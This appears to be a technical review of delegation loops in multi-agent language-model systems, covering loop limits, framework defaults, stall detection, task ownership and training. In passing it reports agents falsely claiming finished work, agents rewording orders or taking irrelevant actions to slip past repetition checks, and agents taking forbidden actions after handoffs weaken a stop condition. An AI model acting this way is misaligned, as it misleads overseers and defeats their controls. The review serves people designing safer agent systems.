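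No published system appears to apply exactly this check to tasks, but the necessary parts exist. *AgentCap* verifies permissions by following the chain of delegation from the leaf to the root. At each link, it checks that the signature is valid, that the permissions stay within those of the agent above, and that no one has withdrawn them. This is meant to prevent an agent from gaining powers its parent didn't have, but an agent can still pass on its whole task with the same or narrower permissions.

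OpenClaw keeps a record that would suit an ancestry check. Its host software records which session created each subagent, and the model can't supply or change this information. OpenClaw uses it to decide which memories a subagent may see. A developer could add each subagent's task to the same record.

Deciding whether two tasks are the same is still the hard part. Suppose agent A asks B for a pickaxe, and B asks A for three planks to make it with. B's request is useful, but a rule that stopped B from sending A anything would block it. If the rule instead allowed any order that B labeled as a new task, B could reword the pickaxe order and send it back to A.

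Standard task names would stop an agent from avoiding the check for repeated orders by rewording them. In a game, the software could record the item and quantity, so that "craft a wooden pickaxe" and "make one pickaxe out of wood" became the same entry. The agent might still ask for two pickaxes instead of one, so the software would also need to treat a larger order for the same item as a repeat. Tasks such as "find out why the program crashes" are much harder to standardise.

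An ancestry check would also need to exempt the root's first order. If a user asks the root for a wooden pickaxe, the root already holds the pickaxe task, so without the exemption it couldn't give that task to a leaf. The exemption wouldn't reopen the loop, because agents later in the chain couldn't use it.

### Which loop each rule stops

| Rule | Circular delegation | Descending delegation | Repeated reassignment |
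|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves have no delegation tool | Stops it if leaves have no other way to give orders | Stops it under the same condition | No effect |
| No identical instructions | Stops exact copies only | Stops exact copies only | No effect |
| Each subagent keeps part of the work | Stops it only if the kept part really comes out of the task | Stops it under the same condition, if parallel calls also count | No effect |
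| No task that an agent above holds | Stops it if the software recognises the task | Stops it under the same condition | No effect |

The last column is the same for every rule because repeated reassignment doesn't depend on an agent passing on the task it received. For example, a root that is building a house may repeat a pickaxe order to a leaf that has already failed for lack of wood. The rules allow the second order because the leaf has no delegation tool, the order differs from the root's own instructions, the root has kept the rest of the house, and no agent above the leaf holds the pickaxe task. To refuse that order, the software would need to check whether the first one failed and whether the leaf still has no wood.

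A developer can combine the rules for the other two loops by removing the delegation tool from agents that never need it and requiring the rest to hand on a smaller set of named items than they received. An ancestry check is most useful where existing agents can command one another, since removing the tool there would also block useful requests.

Refusing an agent's attempt to delegate doesn't ensure that the agent does the work. The designs of Zhu and colleagues and of Ehrlich and Blackman both return a message telling the agent what to do instead, but the agent may not follow it. It might reword the request and try again, invent a better account of the work it is keeping for itself, or give up. Neither source describes a limit on rejected attempts, so an agent that kept trying could use up model calls without creating a subagent.

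## When do limits on depth, turns and spending stop a loop?

A limit stops a loop if software counts something that rises as the loop continues and no agent can reset the count. Even then, the limit only turns an endless loop into a failed task. Limits on individual agents also do little to control the cost of a whole team. In a tree with five children per agent and three levels below the root, a run can make 3,120 model calls while every agent stays within its limit of 20 calls.

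### What each limit counts

Software can count how often agents have passed a task on, even if it doesn't understand the task. An agent therefore can't get around a limit on that count by rewording an instruction, as it could get around a rule against identical instructions.

A depth limit caps the number of levels of agents below the root. The software places each new agent one level below its parent and doesn't create agents beyond the limit. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that runs agents for weeks and allows three levels of delegation by default. A depth limit stops agents from endlessly delegating to new agents below them, but it doesn't stop a root from repeating an order to the same leaf, since that leaf is always one level down. It also may not stop two existing agents from handing a task back and forth, since they can do so without adding levels.

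A handoff limit caps how many times a task can change hands, so the count has to travel with the task. It can be much lower than a turn limit, because a job that needs 100 model calls may need only two or three handoffs. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, handoffs use up turns. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that a handoff switches the current agent and repeats the same loop, so two agents that keep handing a task to each other share one turn limit.

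A turn limit usually counts the model calls that one agent makes. Brady's planner gets five turns, the researcher eight and the coder ten. Each new agent's count starts at zero, so this kind of limit doesn't stop a chain of agents from growing.

A time limit works even when an agent is stuck waiting and no other count is rising. But it can also stop a team that is making slow progress. The Gemini team that beat Minecraft worked for 27 hours and 14 minutes, so a one-day limit would have stopped it a little over three hours before it killed the dragon.

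A spending limit needs a component that tracks every agent's calls. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes one such component, a gateway that passes requests from agents to models. In its example, the gateway allows 25 calls and $5 per session and refuses calls after the 25th with a "too many requests" error. The count covers a team only if all its agents send the same session number. The count also expires after an hour by default, so a long loop might get a new allowance. Spending can exceed the limit too, because the cost of a call is known only when the call ends, and many agents may be calling at once.

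### The defaults in five frameworks

| Framework | Default limit | What it counts | What happens at the limit | Date of documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 10,007 | Steps in one run | Error | November 2026 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 | Turns in one run, including handoffs | Error, unless the developer has supplied a handler | November 2025 |
| CrewAI | 20 or 25 | One agent's attempts at one task | The agent must give its best answer | June and August 2026 |
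| AutoGen | None | Turns in a group chat | Not applicable | Undated |
| Google ADK | 500 | Model calls in one run | Error | November 2026 |

LangGraph's figure looks very large partly because it counts "super-steps". Developers using the framework define work as a graph of nodes, and according to LangChain's *Graph API*, nodes that run in parallel share one super-step. The default was 10,000 in slightly earlier versions. LangChain's *recursion_limit*, a reference page for a related library, still gave 25 in August 2026, the number older guides often quote.

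Developers find this unit confusing. In the forum thread *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, a user called nirgi asked how a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls had fitted under a limit of 50. Another member explained that the tool calls had run in about 16 parallel batches, so the run took only about 33 to 35 steps. In the simplest set-up, each model call uses about two steps, one for the model and one for its tools, so the default limit would allow roughly 5,000 model calls. Two agents that just passed an order back and forth might need only one step per call, and could make about 10,000 calls before the error.

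The OpenAI default comes from the definition of the function that starts a run, as reproduced in Tessl's *Core Agents*. With a limit of ten turns, agents A and B could pass the pickaxe order between them about ten times.

CrewAI's *Agents* page lists the default limit as 20, while its *Customize Agents* page lists it as 25. Developers can also set a time limit, but there is none by default.

AutoGen, from Microsoft, is the only one of the five with no default limit. According to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._round_robin_group_chat*, a group chat runs indefinitely unless the developer adds a condition for ending it. Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.conditions* lists some, such as a maximum number of messages. AutoGen now gets fixes but no new features, as reported in VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*.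 Microsoft (2026) calls Agent Framework its successor, but projects built on AutoGen still have its defaults.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) comes closest to limiting the whole team. Its *Runtime Configuration* documentation describes a cap on all model calls in a run. A developer can remove the cap by setting it to zero, which Google advises against in production. The reference for the Java version shows that ADK counts calls separately for each invocation, so an agent that managed to start a separate run would presumably get a new count.

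### What happens at the limit

If A and B pass the pickaxe order back and forth until they reach a limit, the software can stop with an error, make the last agent act, or return the task to the root or a person.

An error makes the failure hard to miss, but it can throw away useful work. When nirgi's agent hit LangGraph's limit, the program that called it would get no partial result. The reply in the thread suggested saving the state after each step, so that the developer could recover it or continue the run with a higher limit. Continuing with a higher limit helps an agent that was nearly finished, but an agent in a delegation loop would only keep looping.

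A developer can also replace the error with a prewritten message. OpenAI's example tells the user that the agent couldn't finish within the turn limit. This is safer than CrewAI's approach of requiring a best answer, because an agent that must answer after only exchanging orders might claim to have made a pickaxe when it hasn't.

Of these outcomes, only forcing the last agent to execute might produce the pickaxe straight away. Claude Code does something like this when it withholds the delegation tool at the deepest level. Forcing execution works if the last agent has the right tools, enough information and some turns left. The last agent in a descending chain of identical agents quite likely has all three. In a circle of specialists, the limit may fall on the wrong one, so that a researcher has to do the writer's job. ReDel's failed chains suggest that the last agent can fail even when all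 the agents are identical.

Returning the task to the root lets the team change the plan. Brady's subagents can't ask the user for help, so they report back to the agent that called them. If any of their tools failed, the software adds a warning that the result may be unreliable. But the root may send out the same order again, giving the leaf a full new allowance of turns. To prevent this, the software needs to count failed attempts at the task as well as turns within each attempt.

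*From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes a fixed order for recovery. The system first retries the failed step, then changes a small part of the plan, and makes a new plan only if both fail. Each stage has a limit. This order would suit the leaf with no wood, because a retry would fail but adding an order for wood is a small change to the plan. Wei reports no experiments, so we don't know how often the second stage would find the right change.

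A person can notice that the order makes no sense, but only if someone is available. OpenAI's newer developer guide, also called *Running agents*, treats a request for human approval as a pause, after which the run continues from the same state, but it treats reaching the turn limit as a failure. A developer who wants a person to step in at the limit therefore has to arrange it.

### How a team can stay within every agent's limit

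If every agent creates *b* children and there are *d* levels below the root, the number of agents is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ.

With *b* = 5 and *d* = 3, the team has 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents. At 20 turns each, they can make 156 × 20 = 3,120 model calls.

| Levels below the root | Agents | Model calls at 20 turns each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 120 |
| 2 | 31 | 620 |
| 3 | 156 | 3,120 |
| 4 | 781 | 15,620 |
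| 5 | 3,906 | 78,120 |

Adding a level multiplies the number of calls by about five, while doubling the turn limit only doubles it. The calculation also assumes a limit of five children per agent. If each agent could create one child per turn and kept its last turn for a report, it could have 19 children. Three levels would then contain 7,240 agents, which could make 144,800 calls.

A depth limit doesn't restrict how many agents one agent can start directly. Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection* describes a similar limit in ordinary app-building software, on how many times workflows can start one another in succession. One workflow that started 1,000 others would not trigger it, because each would be only one level deep.

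Repeated reassignment can use many model calls even in a team of two. Suppose the root has 20 turns and its only leaf has 20 turns per attempt. The root assigns the pickaxe task 19 times and gives up on its last turn, and the leaf uses all 20 turns on every attempt. Together they make 20 + 19 × 20 = 400 calls, and neither exceeds its limit.

A limit on the whole run solves this problem because all the agents share one allowance. Google's default of 500 calls would end the 156-agent run after about 16 percent of its possible calls. It would also end a productive run of that size, since 500 calls is only about three per agent. Developers therefore have to set this limit to suit the size of the job.

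CrewAI recently added a limit aimed more directly at repetition. According to CrewAI's *Overview of an Agent*, the software stops a task when an agent has called the same tool with the same arguments and received the same result five times. The calls don't have to be consecutive, and developers can't change the number. Because CrewAI agents delegate through a tool, this should catch a manager that keeps sending the same order and getting the same reply. It would miss the loop if the manager reworded the order or the worker's reply changed slightly. It could also stop an agent that was repeatedly checking, with good reason, whether a slow job had finished.

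### Finding loops that no limit covers

A program can contain a limit that doesn't apply to all of its loops. IAL-Scan, the scanner that Hou and colleagues ran on thousands of agent projects, looks for such cases. They define an infinite agentic loop as a path in a program that can keep leading back to more model calls, tool calls or agent runs, or keep lengthening the history, with no effective limit on the path. A loop that ends only when the model's output ends it meets this definition, because nothing guarantees such an output.

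One example comes from an open-source project called bisheng. The program calls a model, and if the output includes a web search request, the program adds the request to the conversation and calls the model again. The loop ends only when the model's output contains no search request, and the conversation grows with each round.

The scanner first translates a project's Python code into a common description of its loops, model calls, growing histories and limits. It needs built-in knowledge of each framework, because a handoff or a step in a LangGraph workflow may not look like a loop in the code. It then joins these pieces into a graph and searches for groups of nodes where execution can return to its starting point. At this stage it ignores exits and limits, so it still finds loops with weak exits.

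For each loop, the scanner checks whether the repeated part costs money or adds to the history, what decides whether the loop continues, and whether a limit covers it. The last check depends on which loop the limit applies to. Suppose a writer agent may take ten turns per draft, and an evaluator sends drafts back until it accepts one. The writer's limit caps the turns spent on each draft but not the number of drafts, so the scanner would report the outer loop.

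The scan produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 removed those that looked harmless, which left 74. Two of the researchers reviewed each by hand and confirmed the 68 failures. These came from 47 projects, about 0.7 percent of the 6,549 scanned. The other six candidates had limits that the scanner had missed, such as a counter outside the loop.

| Type of loop | Confirmed failures | Projects |
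|---|---|---|
| Retries without a limit | 17 | 10 |
| Repeated tool calls without a limit | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents without a turn limit | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow loops without an effective limit | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the system without a limit | 7 | 2 |
| Repeated runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 4 |

The five cases in the last row include evaluators that keep rejecting work as well as delegation loops. Some of the 14 conversations may also involve agents that pass a task back and forth.

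AutoGen accounted for 22 of the 68 failures, which fits its lack of a default limit. LangGraph accounted for 23 despite having one. A likely reason is that a loop inside a single node runs within one super-step, so LangGraph's limit never counts the loop's rounds. An assistant published by NVIDIA had a loop that could escape a limit this way. It called the model again whenever the answer came back empty, adding another message to the history each time. The study doesn't report how many projects used each framework, so we can't compare failure rates.

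OpenAI's Codex, a general coding agent, was worse than the scanner at finding these loops. On the 264 projects with candidates, it found 50 of the 68 failures, used about 34 times as many tokens as the scanner, and timed out or failed on 75 projects. The scanner was somewhat inconsistent because it uses a language model. In three runs on the same projects, it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures.

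Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks apply limits wherever a loop can form and carry them across handoffs. They advise developers to cap turns, retries and the size of the message history, and not to rely on the model to stop.

### Why the true number is probably higher

The scanner accepts a framework's default as an effective limit. A circular workflow that LangGraph would stop after 10,007 steps therefore doesn't count as a failure, even though it could waste thousands of model calls. The study also leaves out agents that stay within their limits but make no progress.

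The scanner covers only Python projects built with any of eight frameworks. It does not cover teams that run inside products such as Claude Code, or programs whose developers wrote their own scheduling software.

Hou and colleagues also checked 239 places that only Codex or direct prompting of GPT-5.5 had flagged, and found seven real failures that their scanner had missed. But they ran these comparisons only on the 264 projects where the scanner had already found a candidate. They did not check the other 6,285 projects for missed failures.

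However, the count may include loops that could run forever but never do, because the researchers read the code without running the programs. A model that reliably stops asking for searches, for example, might never trigger the bisheng loop.

### Should there be a fixed limit on depth?

A fixed depth limit needs only one number per agent, and no chain of delegation can exceed it, whatever the models do. Wei would go further and exclude plans that expand recursively. The work would follow a fixed graph without cycles, and any change would require a new version of the plan. Wei accepts that such a system could do fewer kinds of work but argues that it would be easier to control and check. In a survey of 70 open-source agent projects, Wei found that failure loops were common in systems that arrange work as a graph and rare in those built as state machines, which move between a fixed set of conditions.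 These observations are qualitative and don't isolate the effect of depth.

A depth limit can also stop useful work. On the hardest firmware task, half of FirmHive's trees were at least nine levels deep, so a limit of three would have cut most of them short. Other researchers have trained agents to work ten levels deep, and Ehrlich and Blackman consider a depth limit unnecessary if every agent has to keep part of its task. Step limits have a similar problem. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* says that reaching the limit often indicates an infinite loop, but that complex graphs may reach it naturally.

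A depth limit restricts a job less when each agent can divide its work among more agents. Suppose a team has to review 40 files. If each agent splits its list in two, it takes six levels to get down to single files, so a limit of three would leave eight agents with five files each. If each agent splits its list four ways, three levels allow 64 agents, enough for one file each. Tracing data through a program can't be divided this way, because an agent doesn't know which function comes next until it has read the current one. To stay within the limit, an agent would have to examine several functions itself.

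Depth is also a poor guide to cost. At 20 turns per agent, the chain of 70 agents described in *Harness as a Language* could make at most 1,400 calls, less than half as many as the tree with only three levels below its root. A developer mainly worried about the bill should therefore limit the whole run first. A depth limit is more useful as a warning that agents may be passing a task on without working on it, which a separate check for stalled work can then confirm or rule out.

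The reply to nirgi recommends choosing the maximum number of model and tool calls from what the job needs, and ending the run cleanly when it reaches either limit. LangGraph's step limit should then be five to ten times what the longest legitimate run needs, so that it stops only a runaway program. Developers could choose a depth limit similarly, by recording how deep their successful runs go and leaving some room above that.

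## How can a root agent tell that work has stopped, and restart it?

A root agent can tell that work has stopped by checking for results, such as a new item or an edited file, because agents can exchange messages indefinitely without producing anything. To restart the work, the root also needs to know why the work stopped, but leaves often don't report this. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found that single agents still answered about 73 percent of questions correctly after hitting a blocked web page, compared with 52 to 54 percent for teams whose root delegated the search.

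### What the root can observe

After ordering a pickaxe, a root can look at the leaf's messages, anything the leaf hands over, and the game itself. A reply such as "Got it!" is poor evidence of work because the leaf can send it without doing anything. The leaf can also report that the pickaxe is ready without having made it, but the root can check that report. A pickaxe in the leaf's inventory is the best evidence.

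Chen and colleagues wrote similar distinctions into the prompt for their progress monitor, the model call that assesses each of the Minecraft team's tasks. The monitor receives the task, the recent conversation and, occasionally, the contents of nearby chests. Under the prompt's rules, a leaf that is silent or replies only "Got it!" hasn't started. A leaf shows that it has started by announcing the task, and it later reports success or failure. After a failure, it also gives the reason and lists its inventory, so the root can see, for example, that it has no wood. In one of the prompt's examples, the monitor should conclude that a leaf has failed to craft a pickaxe because it has 11 logs and no equipment.

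The monitor gives each task a final status of success, fail or unknown. A leaf that never started and a leaf that is still mining both get "unknown", so a planner that uses only the status can't tell them apart. The prompt also sets no deadline for starting, although one would be easy to add because the messages include times.

A leaf may also have stopped running altogether. *Agent Team Work Zone* (Wang, 2026), a design manual for long-lived teams of Claude Code agents, describes leads that kept messaging teammates after a restart had ended them. Under Wang's rule, a teammate counts as alive only if it answers a new message in the current session. An entry in the team's configuration file or a status field marked "active" isn't enough, and even an answer soon goes out of date. This test finds dead agents but not delegation loops, because agents passing a pickaxe order around would answer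 promptly.

### The stall counter in Magentic-One

*Magentic-One* (2024), a paper about a team of agents from Microsoft, describes a way of tracking progress that several later systems adopted. The root, called the Orchestrator, directs four other agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run it. It keeps two written records. The task ledger contains known facts, facts to look up or work out, educated guesses and a plan. The progress ledger covers the current step, and the Orchestrator fills it in by answering five questions:

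- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

If the team is repeating itself or making no progress, the Orchestrator adds one to a stall counter. The team carries on while the counter is at two or below, which gives it a chance to recover from small errors. When the counter passes two, the Orchestrator works out what may have gone wrong, what it has learned and what to do differently. It then updates the facts and rewrites the plan, and all the agents clear their contexts before starting again.

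Suppose a root using this method orders a pickaxe from a leaf that has no wood. After three failure reports in a row, the counter reaches three and the root has to revise its plan. It can add the missing wood to its list of facts and order logs first. Clearing the agents' contexts may also help with circular delegation, because the agents no longer read the earlier handoffs, but they also lose anything useful that the Orchestrator didn't record.

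The new plan may be no better than the old one, so the system also needs a maximum number of attempts or a time limit. A more basic weakness is that the Orchestrator judges progress largely from the conversation, so if a leaf doesn't report why it failed, the root may replan without fixing the problem.

### How later systems define a stall

Later systems give the root more specific signs to look for. *GeoFaham* (2026), which describes agents that analyse maps and images for disaster response, keeps the two ledgers but lists what can cause a stall: repeated tool errors, empty outputs, missing files, gaps in image coverage and unmet dependencies. When these hold up the work, the root records the failure and revises the plan. In *OrchVis* (2025), software checks each subgoal against conditions it can test, marks the subgoal as achieved or not, and flags incomplete results for the user.

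Designers have also restricted who can declare a task finished. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, each ledger entry has an identifier, a task, an owner and a status, and only the root can change it. A subagent therefore can't mark its own task as done, though it could still mislead the root with a false report. A prompt in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) lets the root add and change tasks but has a separate evaluator decide whether a task succeeded. Cursor's judge agent had a similar role but decided whether the whole project should continue.

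A root can handle retries without a language model. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work on a sales tax, uses ordinary program code as the root. If a worker's output fails a check, arrives late or is incomplete, the code retries the subtask up to a fixed number of times. It then marks the case as failed and keeps the record for analysis. The retry limit ends repeated reassignment, but the code can't make a new plan. This design works here because the developers know the order of the subtasks in advance.

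*Clarus* (2026) describes a research team in which a failed check changes the plan. During an experiment, an auditing agent found that the origin of some components was in doubt and that there was too little evidence, so it gave the subtask a score of zero. The system then paused at a checkpoint and replaced the plan for the experiment instead of starting to assemble the research paper.

A root can replan more sensibly if the reason for a failure stays attached to the task. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) stores the reason with the task, along with a summary of the evidence. Its task records also distinguish resolved tasks from exhausted ones, which ended without succeeding.

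### When a failure never reaches the root

Stojanovska and colleagues tested delegation on simple questions that an agent could answer with a web search. Each prompt asked for several separate facts, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. The prompts came in four sets, covering books, economic growth, the ages of Nobel Prize winners and the launch years of products. Each set had one version with facts from before the models' training data ended and another with newer facts. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

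The researchers compared a model without tools, a single agent with web search, a root that could choose whether to delegate, and a root that had to delegate. Neither root could search the web. Each request from a root went to a fresh copy of the same model, called an executor, which could search and open pages but returned only its final answer.

The delegating teams had a larger search budget. On the growth questions, a single agent could run 8 searches and open 12 pages. A root could make 8 requests, and each executor could run 2 searches and open 3 pages, for a total of 16 searches and 24 pages.

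| Set-up | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | 53% | 1% |
| Single agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Root can choose to delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Root must delegate | 77% | 66% |

A root that had to delegate did worse than a single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, question set and period, and better in 10. GPT-5 lost the most accuracy. On newer growth figures, it fell from 89 percent as a single agent to 35 percent when it had to delegate.

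Some errors began with the root's instructions. One prompt asked about *The Night We Met*, a novel from 2026, but the GPT-5 root told its executor to find the release year of a song with that title. The executor gave the correct year for the song, so the team's answer about the book was wrong.

The growth questions included a clear case of repeated reassignment. The root told an executor to get a figure from the World Bank's website, but the site's policy on automated visitors blocked the page. The executor didn't report this. The root asked again, and the same policy blocked the next attempt.

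The root could see that it was repeating a request but not why the request kept failing. Each executor could see the blocked page, but it started with an empty context and so didn't know about earlier attempts. No agent had both pieces of information, so none knew to suggest a different source. A single agent would have seen the error and could have looked elsewhere. Only the limit on requests guaranteed that the repetition would stop.

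The study doesn't report how often this exact sequence occurred, but access errors affected 13 percent of page visits by single agents, 17 percent when the root had to delegate and 20 percent when it could choose whether to delegate. The gap in accuracy on the affected questions was about 20 percentage points, roughly twice the overall gap on newer facts. This fits the idea that unreported errors make recovery harder. But the set-ups may have hit errors on different questions, so some of the gap may reflect harder questions.

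Roots also repeated requests that had already succeeded. They immediately delegated the same task again after 6.6 percent of answers about older facts and 8.6 percent of answers about newer ones. The rates were almost the same for correct answers, at 6.4 and 8.8 percent, so the decision to ask again had little to do with whether the answer was wrong.

Telling executors to report every page they can't open had mixed results when Stojanovska and colleagues tried it with two models on the newer growth questions. When the root had to delegate, GPT-5's score rose from 35 to 44 percent, still far below the 89 percent it scored alone, while gpt-oss-120b's fell from 73 to 64 percent. With only 30 prompts, chance could explain much of either change. A failure report can help only if the root uses it to change the next order. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may be better at this.

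### Who is responsible for a task?

A team can avoid losing tasks between agents by following a few rules about ownership. Every task has one named owner. An agent that gives a task away stays responsible until the receiver accepts it. An owner that can't finish a task returns it with a reason.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard that would support these rules. The standard has separate events for assigning, accepting, declining, starting and completing a task, and software adds each event to a permanent log. Each task record names the agent or person who delegated the task and the one who received it. If the log shows an assignment but no acceptance, whoever assigned the task still has to follow it up. An agent can also formally abstain from a decision, so the others don't have to guess what its silence means. The standard is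 still a draft, and simple implementations can merge several of these events into a general task update, so a developer who wants to enforce acceptance should keep them separate.

Accepting a task, like replying "Got it!", doesn't prove that work has begun. Agents A and B could accept the pickaxe task from each other indefinitely, and the log would still record exactly who owned it at each point. The root agent could easily find the loop in that log, but only an execution event would show that the loop had ended.

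Wang learned why a task needs a single owner from a problem with archiving messages between agents. When a message had several recipients, each left the archiving to the others, and finished messages piled up. Wang solved this by letting only the sender archive a message, and the sender sees the result before doing so. When an agent in Wang's system hands over a task, it keeps the task in its own file and marks it as handed off.

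An owner can still receive a weaker version of the original duty. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies handoffs in which work had to stop until somebody met a condition. In one example, a reviewer finds that a summary lacks the security approval required before anyone can send it to a vendor. The handoff note mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent tries to send the summary.

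In the main experiment, when a note deferred responsibility for the problem, it weakened or lost the condition in 76.7 percent of cases, and the next agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8 percent. Repeated summarising over several handoffs weakened the condition more often (97.2 percent) but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9 percent). Neither problem occurred when the note carried the original condition unchanged.

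The researchers chose types of handoff that might weaken a condition, so these rates don't measure how often conditions weaken in ordinary teams. They also tested only duties to stop, but a duty to act could plausibly weaken in the same way. An order to "craft the pickaxe yourself" could become "make sure we get a pickaxe", which makes another handoff more likely.

Sun and colleagues then repaired a set of damaged notes by adding a stop label, the unmet condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. The share of runs in which the next agent recognised that it had to stop rose from 6.2 to 99.2 percent, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2 percent to zero. Recognition was 92.2 percent without that person's name, but 40.6 percent without the stop label. For delegation, this suggests that naming an owner isn't enough. The software should also copy the duty, such as "do this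 yourself or return it with a reason", unchanged into every handoff.

### A procedure for detecting loops

A developer could combine these ideas as follows. Nobody appears to have tested this exact combination, so the threshold of three is only a starting point.

1. Give each task an identifier that stays the same when agents reword it. A subtask also carries the identifier of its parent task.
2. Log every delegation, every action on the task and every failure, with its reason.
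3. Count the delegations since the last action, including delegations of subtasks.
4. Raise a flag if the count reaches three or if a task returns to an earlier owner.
5. If the current holder has the tools and materials, order it to execute the task and block it from passing the task on. If an attempt has failed for a reason the root can fix, reassign the task with new information or get what is missing first. If nobody can find the reason, or the same failure continues after a change of plan, ask a person.

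Here is an invented log for a team whose leaves, A and B, can still give each other orders.

| Line | Event | Delegations since last action | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Root orders A to craft a pickaxe | 1 | |
| 2 | A passes the task to B | 2 | |
| 3 | B passes it back to A | 3 | Count of three, earlier owner |
| 4 | A tries to craft it and fails for lack of wood | 0 | |
| 5 | Root orders A to craft it again | 1 | Earlier owner |
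| 6 | Root orders A to gather three logs first | 2 | |
| 7 | A gathers three logs | 0 | |
| 8 | Root orders A to craft the pickaxe | 1 | Earlier owner |
| 9 | A crafts it, and it appears in A's inventory | 0 | |

At line 3, the software orders A to craft the pickaxe and blocks another handoff. A's attempt fails, but the team now knows why. At line 5, the root makes the mistake that leads to repeated reassignment. A's failed attempt reset the count, which is now only one, so a rule based on the count alone would miss the problem. The flag for an earlier owner catches it, and the software holds the order and reminds the root that A still has no wood. This leads to the order for logs.

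Line 8 triggers the same flag, but A now has wood, so the software lets the order through. If A had reported no trees nearby, and a search elsewhere had also failed, the root should have asked a person.

The same count catches descending delegation. If the root creates C and gives it the whole task, C does the same with D, and D does the same with E, the count reaches three when E receives the task. A chain of agents tracing data through a program wouldn't raise this flag if each agent read a function before passing on the next one.

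A developer can also detect repetition without task identifiers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests storing a short code for each recent action and its result, and checking whether the same pair recurs. To catch reworded repeats, it suggests scoring how similar consecutive actions are in meaning and flagging scores above 0.95. *The cognitive companion* (2026) reports that OpenHands, an agent framework, uses fixed rules to detect five patterns of stuck behaviour, but argues that such rules miss subtler repetition in meaning.

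Any action resets the count, so an agent could defeat the procedure by opening one irrelevant page before passing on the whole task. For longer jobs, the software should reset the count only when there is evidence of progress, such as another file reviewed or another test passed.

### What users notice

Users often report that agents keep running without making progress. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find complaints about how agents had handled delegated work. They sorted 6,623 reported failures into 23 categories. The largest, with 1,017 reports (15.4 percent), was "unbounded or idle execution", in which an agent keeps running or using resources without meaningful progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

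These reports concern people delegating to agents, and the category also includes single agents that get stuck, so the figure isn't a rate of delegation loops. Reddit users may be more likely to post about unusual or frustrating failures. The researchers therefore surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom rated five categories. Of the 17 who rated unbounded or idle execution, 11 had experienced it. With so few people, the true share among similar users could be from about 40 to 85 percent.

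Another 10.3 percent of the Reddit reports described agents that misreported their own actions, for example by claiming to have updated a file they hadn't changed. A root therefore has good reason to check the file as well as the agent's report. Complaints that an agent had created unnecessary subagents or given them too much authority made up only 0.6 percent. But users may rarely see what happens between agents, so a delegation loop could look to them like one agent that never finishes.

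Mittal and colleagues found only three papers on reducing unbounded or idle execution, and none covered agents acting on a user's behalf. Related work is harder to find because researchers use different names for the problem, including "infinite agentic loop" and "semantic livelock". One survey participant already follows a simple version of the detection procedure, limiting time and repetition and stopping an agent that repeats work without progress.

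### Slow work that looks like a loop

A healthy run can include a long exchange of messages. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes two Magentic-One runs that took 71 and 90 messages to produce an answer. A monitor that stopped teams after 50 messages would have ended both. Tasks such as training a model or running a large set of tests can also go for hours without a new result.

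A monitor's small errors add up over a long run. Suppose a root checks a healthy team 90 times, and each check has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly detecting a stall. If the root replans after three stalls in total, it has about an 83 percent chance of interrupting the team for no reason. If it replans only after three stalls in a row, the chance is about 1 percent, but one mistaken report of progress during a real loop would reset the count.

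The right response to an uncertain signal depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Wang's system checks whether a teammate has saved its notes in the past 15 minutes before letting it go idle. If it hasn't, the system blocks it from going idle and sends a reminder. The system stops blocking after a few reminders, or if the notes file is missing. Wang reasons that a missed save loses a few minutes of notes, while a wrongly blocked teammate stops working. Wang also had to fix a false alarm in which a user in another time zone thought the save time hadn't changed.

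If a leaf seems stuck, the root should ask for its latest result before replanning, because asking takes one message and replanning may throw away hours of work. For a slow job, the leaf can say when it expects the next result, and the root can wait until then before raising an alarm.

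## Can agents be trained to judge when to delegate?

Training can make agents delegate more often and solve harder tasks as a result, but nobody appears to have measured undercommitment before and after training. In the most detailed experiment, a small model trained to delegate solved 88 percent of hard crafting tasks, compared with 20 percent for the same model trained to work alone. Some training rewards may also encourage agents to delegate when they shouldn't. Under one, an agent can earn more reward by handing on its whole task than by doing it.

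### The choice at each step

Suppose an agent is asked for a wooden pickaxe. At each step it can execute (for example, turn logs into planks), delegate some or all of the job, or finish by reporting a result. Training changes the model that makes this choice, instead of restricting the choice with prompts, rules or limits.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a score, called a reward, for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make the choices that led to high rewards more likely.

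Delegation is hard to reward fairly because the result arrives late and depends on many agents. If a team of 20 fails, the failure doesn't show which agent should have kept its task.

### One model in every position

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a method (RAO) that trains a single model to be every agent in the team. Each agent works by writing short Python programs, which can call a function named launch_subagent to start another copy of the model with an empty context. That copy can start copies of its own, so the team grows into a tree while it works, as in ReDel.

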